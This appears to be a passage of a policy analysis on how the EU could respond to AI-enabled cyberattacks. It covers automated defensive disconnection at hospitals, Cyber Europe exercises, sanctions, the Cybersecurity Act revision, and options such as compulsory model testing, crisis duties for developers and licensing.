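The European Commission's IT department plans to use software that responds automatically to attacks in certain high-risk situations, with strict controls and people remaining in charge. *European Commission plans to use AI to respond faster to cyberattacks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan, based on an undated document that Politico obtained and reported on in October. According to the document, some attacks will begin outside office hours, spread quickly or steal a lot of data before staff can respond.

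The Commission blacked out the details of those situations in the version that Politico received. This is understandable, because an attacker who knew the triggers could avoid them, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the controls are strict enough. The cyber team had asked for internal approval, and it was unclear whether anyone was using the plan. Politico's report came out about a week before the Commission detected the October attack.

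In the invented attack, software could have helped the first hospital by automatically disconnecting its file-transfer server at 01:00, before the agents moved on. Such software will sometimes disconnect a server for no good reason. If it did so 20 times a year, for half an hour each time, the hospital would lose ten hours of file transfers a year. But if it also prevented one attack every three years that would have kept the server offline for ten days, it would save an average of 80 hours a year, so it would be worth using on a file-transfer server.

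As with automatic patching, the same calculation would be a poor guide for a machine that keeps a patient alive. Large automatic actions are also dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including many in hospitals. If a defensive system could switch off the computers in every hospital in a country, a mistake might do as much harm as a criminal attack.

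Attackers might also trigger the defensive software deliberately. If a few strange requests are enough to disconnect a power company's servers, a criminal could disrupt the company without breaking in. The software should therefore require more than one sign of an attack before it acts, and limit how many machines it disconnects in an hour.

A hospital could decide in advance which defensive actions need a person's approval. Software could automatically block a suspicious address, suspend a staff login or isolate a laptop, as long as the action expires after an hour unless a person confirms it. Disconnecting a whole department would need approval from a named person on duty with the authority to decide within five minutes. Doctors would have to agree to any change that affects equipment in use on a patient. These rules take little effort to write, but small hospitals may struggle to have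 someone on duty every night.

More capable tools will not be available soon. The Action Plan mentions three EU research projects that include AI for detecting attacks and repairing systems automatically, but they are due to start only at the end of 2026. Hospitals will need rules for automatic disconnection well before those projects finish.

### Practising for it

ENISA runs a large exercise called Cyber Europe every two years. The exercise simulated attacks on health services in 2022 and on energy companies in 2024, the two sectors in the invented attack. The Commission drew on lessons from EU exercises since 2017 when it drafted the Blueprint. The governments and agencies it consulted wanted a clear, simple and practical document and no new bodies. The final text has 82 numbered points and two annexes, which is a lot to read during an attack, so the flow diagrams matter more than they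 might seem to.

The Blueprint calls for a yearly programme of exercises, the first due by June 2026, and invites ENISA to test the Blueprint at the next Cyber Europe exercise. That test should involve the political level and may include companies and NATO. ENISA should then collect the lessons and propose how to act on them.

An exercise for AI-driven attacks should include at least one model developer and begin at night without warning. Organisers could measure how long participants take to disconnect the first server, to recognise that incidents in two countries are linked, and to reach someone at the developer who can suspend an account. Halfway through, they could reveal that the attackers have moved to an open-weight model. They should publish the response times, at least as averages, so that people can check for improvement at the next exercise.

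Exercises would also reveal smaller problems. For example, countries do not yet have to rate the severity of incidents on the same scale, so an attack that Portugal calls severe might count as moderate in Germany. The Blueprint gives EU-CyCLONe until June 2027 to agree on a common scale. Until then, a rough scale based on how many hospitals cannot treat patients would be better than nothing.

### Finding and punishing the attackers

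The EU can respond to an attack with a public statement, diplomatic pressure or sanctions, such as freezing the attackers' assets and banning them from entering the EU. The EU's foreign policy chief helps prepare the decision, and the Council can impose sanctions only if all member states agree. The EU first imposed sanctions for cyberattacks in July 2020, on six people and three organisations, for attacks that included WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

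Sanctions may discourage a state from attacking again, but they don't help a hospital during an attack. They also require good evidence of who was responsible, and AI tools can make that evidence harder to find. Martin notes that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, the tool that the Commission's attackers reportedly used. Identifying the tool therefore does little to identify the attacker. A developer's records can be more useful, because they may link the attack to a payment, a network address or earlier requests from the same account. If the developer has deleted them by Monday, the EU may never be able to prove who was behind the attack.

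## Does the EU need new law?

The EU would benefit from a few narrow additions to its laws, but applying its existing laws would do more good over the next year. The AI Office can already demand access to a model and order its developer to reduce a danger. But EU law does not oblige developers to let outsiders test every model before release, or to help a national response team during an attack. Lawmakers would probably need at least a year to add such duties, and by then attackers will have much better models.

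### Who wants what

The European Commission says the EU's existing laws are "robust to technological and threat developments" if governments and companies implement them effectively. The best argument for this view is that nobody has had time to find out whether the laws work. The Commission gained its power to fine model developers four months ago, and most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act do not start until December 2027.

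Some governments have not yet done what the older laws require. Ireland was due to implement NIS2 by October 2024. The day after the Action Plan came out, the Commission announced that it would take Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to do so (O'Keeffe, *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice*, 2026). The Irish cabinet has since approved a bill to implement NIS2 (Irish Legal News, *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*, 2026), but until it takes effect, Irish hospitals would gain little from another EU law.

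Critics of the Action Plan say that it relies too much on goodwill. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, writes that Brussels has little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. Le Monde Informatique's *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité* calls the plan timid and says the Commission cannot constrain models that are mostly American. The plan itself gives the Commission no power to do so, but the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect less than four weeks later. The criticism is more convincing for the voluntary measures, because nobody breaks a rule if one of them is late. The Commission, for example, had apparently not published the Access Blueprint by early December.

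The members of the European Parliament whom Bertuzzi quotes had other concerns. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, said that Europe's main dependency was on the infrastructure behind the models, and that too few European companies work at the frontier. New duties for developers would not change either. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, warned companies that hackers would use the latest models to test the companies' systems.

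Some researchers want the EU to enforce its rules properly before it writes more. CEPS argues that the legal text already covers most of the problem, and that the AI Office needs to be able to run its own tests of a model's hacking ability instead of relying on what developers report. The only addition CEPS wants is a set of duties for the sites that distribute models.

Farrell wants binding rules because voluntary restraint depends on every company being careful. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview by choice, and within two weeks OpenAI announced a similarly capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with far looser limits on who could use it. Farrell points out that the AI Act requires an assessment before sale for AI systems used in hiring, but not for models that could help someone attack a hospital. However, the Act lets companies carry out most of those assessments themselves, which weakens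 the comparison.

Industry groups worry about delay. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026), an American non-profit, warns that developers may face inconsistent European and American procedures for testing and access, which would slow the delivery of tools to defenders. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, says in *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026) that the challenge is to make the EU's ambitious rules work in practice. It has a financial interest in this view, since its members would have to pay for new duties. But the company in Ghent would be at a disadvantage if its American competitors could scan their code with a new model a month before it could.

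National governments have spent much of 2026 making digital rules lighter. In June the Council, where they vote, gave final approval to simplifying the AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In October it agreed its position on simpler rules for data protection, privacy and cyber incident reports, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). These governments are unlikely to welcome a licensing system next spring, although a large attack could quickly change their minds.

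### How long does a law take?

Recent laws give a rough idea of how long the EU would need to agree on a new law. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on Cyber Resilience Act* dates that deal to the night of 30 November 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on the Cyber Solidarity Act in March 2024, Agence Europe reported.

| Law | Commission's proposal | Political agreement | Time between |
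|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | April 2021 | December 2023 | 32 months |
| Cyber Resilience Act | September 2022 | November 2023 | 14 months |
| Cyber Solidarity Act | April 2023 | March 2024 | 11 months |
| AI Act simplification | November 2025 | June 2026 (final approval) | 7 months |

The simplification was quick partly because it relaxed rules that companies would have had to follow from August. A law that adds duties will meet more resistance. Companies also get time to prepare once a law is agreed. The Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full four years after it was agreed, and the Commission could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years after it proposed the AI Act.

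Negotiators needed 14 months for the Cyber Resilience Act. At the pace that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about eightfold in that time. Lawmakers should therefore avoid writing today's test scores into a law. They could write down duties that will still make sense for later models, such as letting an outsider test them, and leave the details to rules that the Commission can update.

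They could also save several months by amending a proposal that is already under negotiation.

### The Cybersecurity Act revision

The most relevant open proposal is a replacement for the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which sets out ENISA's tasks. The Commission presented it on 20 January 2026, before the Mythos Preview announcement. Under the proposal, ENISA would issue early alerts about threats, run a helpdesk for ransomware victims and do more to support the national response teams. Each member state would lend the agency two experts, 54 in all, and the agency could raise part of its budget through fees.

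ENISA would also get a default deadline of 12 months to draft each new certification scheme, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission proposes revised Cybersecurity Act to bolster EU cyber resilience*. An organisation could have its overall security certified, and authorities would then presume that it complies with NIS2. Certification would stay voluntary. A hospital could also show the same certificate to an AI developer when applying for access to a restricted model.

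Early alerts would be of limited help in a fast attack. In the invented weekend attack, the Belgian response team took nine hours from the first alarm to understand what was happening, and ENISA could not have warned anyone until it had that information. The revision would also not let ENISA supervise AI developers.

Governments support the proposal's general aims but have many questions. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, records requests for clarification about the alerts, the helpdesk and the fees. Several countries doubted whether they could spare two experts each. Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU's power to regulate its internal market is the right legal basis for the proposal. Twenty-three of the 27 governments sent written comments on the general provisions and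 the part about ENISA.

The European Parliament's lead negotiator, the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová, wants a larger operational role for ENISA and a single reporting point for incidents (Tar, 2026, *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*). Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains* points to the risk of expanding the rules faster than institutions and companies can implement them. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the board that checks the quality of Commission proposals first rejected the Commission's impact assessment, then accepted it with reservations.

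The loudest dispute has been about Chinese equipment. The Commission wanted the power to designate foreign countries as cyber risks, and it wanted to give mobile operators 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' parts from key systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Governments proposed a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. They have now reportedly also dropped the designation of countries because they feared economic retaliation from China, according to Kitson (2026), *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. The EU could still exclude individual companies. Groothuis objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

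Governments that will not name China in a law may also hesitate to impose strict rules on frontier models, such as making OpenAI apply for a licence. Most of the companies affected would be American, and President Trump has already threatened the EU over a fine for Google.

Ireland, which has had its own delay with NIS2, has led the talks since July as chair of the Council. Lithuania takes over in January. Parliament and the Council do not appear to have begun final negotiations, so a deal before the second half of 2027 would be fast.

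### Four possible additions

The dates below are rough estimates. They assume that the Commission proposes changes to the AI Act in spring 2027, and that lawmakers add the other two measures to proposals already under negotiation.

| Addition | Gap it would close | Law that could carry it | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside testing | A developer outside the Code can release a model that no outsider has tested | AI Act | 2028 |
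| Access rules | Developers can turn down European defenders without giving a reason | Cybersecurity Act revision, or Cloud and AI Development Act | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| Help in a crisis | A CSIRT cannot make a developer save records or suspend an account | Cybersecurity Act revision | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| Licences | A model can stay on sale until officials show that it is dangerous | AI Act | 2029 or later |

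#### Compulsory testing

The AI Act makes developers test their own models, and the Code of Practice adds outside evaluators, but only for companies that signed it. An amendment to Article 55 could require an independent test of every model in the systemic-risk class before release. Meta, which did not sign the Code, would then face the same rule as OpenAI. Developers would also have less freedom to choose a friendly tester. Bertuzzi notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred the UK's AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power.

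The practical problem is finding enough testers. Suppose eight developers each release five important versions a year, and a team of five people needs three weeks to test one version for cyber risk. The 40 tests would take one team 120 weeks. If a team works 45 weeks a year, the EU would need three teams, or 15 people. With two teams, ten versions a year would have to wait or go untested. The EU can afford 15 testers but does not yet have them, and a law that took effect before it hired them would only create a backlog of untested versions.

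The amendment should therefore set a deadline for the testers too. If they have not finished within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. This would limit the delay for the company in Ghent. It would also tempt developers to cooperate slowly, so the 30 days should start only when the testers have full access.

A test before release would also miss some of this year's worst incidents, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which began during a test. Companies dispute that the Act applies before release. Lawmakers could settle this by stating that a developer must assess and contain the risks of a systemic-risk model from the start of training, even if the model never goes on sale. This would probably improve safety more than the compulsory test. Developers would object that it gives the AI Office oversight of their research, so the duty should cover only containment and dangerous abilities.

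#### Access for defenders

The Access Blueprint will describe how developers could choose European users, but they will be free to ignore it. A fairly modest binding version could require any developer that offers a restricted model to anyone in the EU to publish its criteria, answer applicants within ten working days and explain each refusal. The developer could still refuse an applicant with poor security.

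Lawmakers could put this in the Cybersecurity Act revision and let ENISA confirm which organisations qualify. They could also put it in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to expand Europe's computing capacity, but the subject fits less well there.

A stronger rule could require developers to serve every qualified hospital and CSIRT. This would probably backfire, because a developer could avoid the duty by not offering the model in Europe at all. Each customer a developer was forced to serve would also add another account for criminals to steal. Neither this rule nor the weaker one would protect European defenders against another US export control order.

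#### Help in a crisis

Today a developer may be slow to answer a CSIRT, or may want a court order before it saves any records. A legal duty to help CSIRTs would be a small burden for developers and could matter a great deal to a hospital under attack.

The law could require each developer of a model with systemic risk to keep an engineer on call, preserve an account's records for 60 days when a CSIRT asks, and suspend accounts being used to attack critical services. The developer would hand over full conversations only after a legal order.

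The revised Cybersecurity Act would probably be a better place for this rule than NIS2, which the Commission has proposed amending at the same time. The Act is a regulation, so the rule would apply in every EU country at once. NIS2 is a directive, so each country would have to write the duty into its own law. For many digital services, NIS2 also gives responsibility to the country where a company has its main EU office. If lawmakers treated AI developers the same way, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably fall under Ireland, because both have their main EU offices in Dublin.

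The main danger is that police and response teams in 27 countries will ask for records too often, and that developers may end up storing everyone's conversations just in case. Criminals could also pose as a CSIRT to have a hospital's account suspended. The law should limit requests to serious attacks, require each CSIRT to use a verified channel and publish the number of requests every year. It should also give wrongly suspended customers a way to regain access within hours.

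#### Licences

Licensing would shift the burden of proof from the Commission to the developer. The Commission now has to show a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can order a developer to act. Under Farrell's proposal, a model in the systemic-risk class would need authorisation before its developer could put it on the EU market, as a medicine does. The case for licensing is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

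However, medicine approval is a poor guide to timing. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new drug, not counting pauses. If the AI Office took as long to license a closed model, criminals might be able to download an equally capable open one before it finished, since open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months. The delay would then keep the better model from the company in Ghent and protect very few people.

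Merger control is a more useful example. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait, usually for 25 working days. If the Commission has neither objected nor opened an investigation by then, they can go ahead. A similar rule would give the AI Office a chance to stop a dangerous release without holding up all the others.

Even a licensing requirement would reach only developers who want to sell in the EU, and Europeans could still download unlicensed models from elsewhere. Lawmakers could stop European cloud companies from running unlicensed models for customers, but hospitals might then lose a cheap tool. A licence could also lead people to think a model is safer than the evidence justifies. A model that passes the licensing checks may turn out to be dangerous a few months later, when somebody connects it to better tools.

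Licensing also requires officials who can recognise a bad safety argument. Until the AI Office has more of them, it would tend either to approve whatever a developer submits or to refuse models it does not understand. For now, the Office would learn more from a duty to test models than from licensing, and the risk would be lower.

### The American 30 days

The United States already has something close to a licensing system, although it is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* noted that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

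Developers have good reason to take part anyway. In June the government also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, and it got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A company that declines to give it early access cannot be sure what the government will do next. Lawfare's analysis concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The Trump administration's framework lacks the protections that normally come with a licence. Licence applicants can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

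The American system is much faster than the European one. The US government stopped two models in a single evening, whereas the AI Office first has to establish that a developer appears to have broken the law. That speed would be valuable if a model were attacking hospitals. But the power to act so quickly is easy to misuse, and companies and customers outside the United States have almost no say in how it is used. The EU's written rules, hearings and courts are slow, but they would give Anthropic a better chance to show that officials had made a mistake.

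The American arrangement also suggests that testing in Europe need not delay releases. If a developer already gives the US government 30 days with a new model, European testers could work during the same period. The US government might object to showing unreleased models to foreign officials, but the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The Commission could ask OpenAI and Anthropic for the same early access without waiting for a new law.
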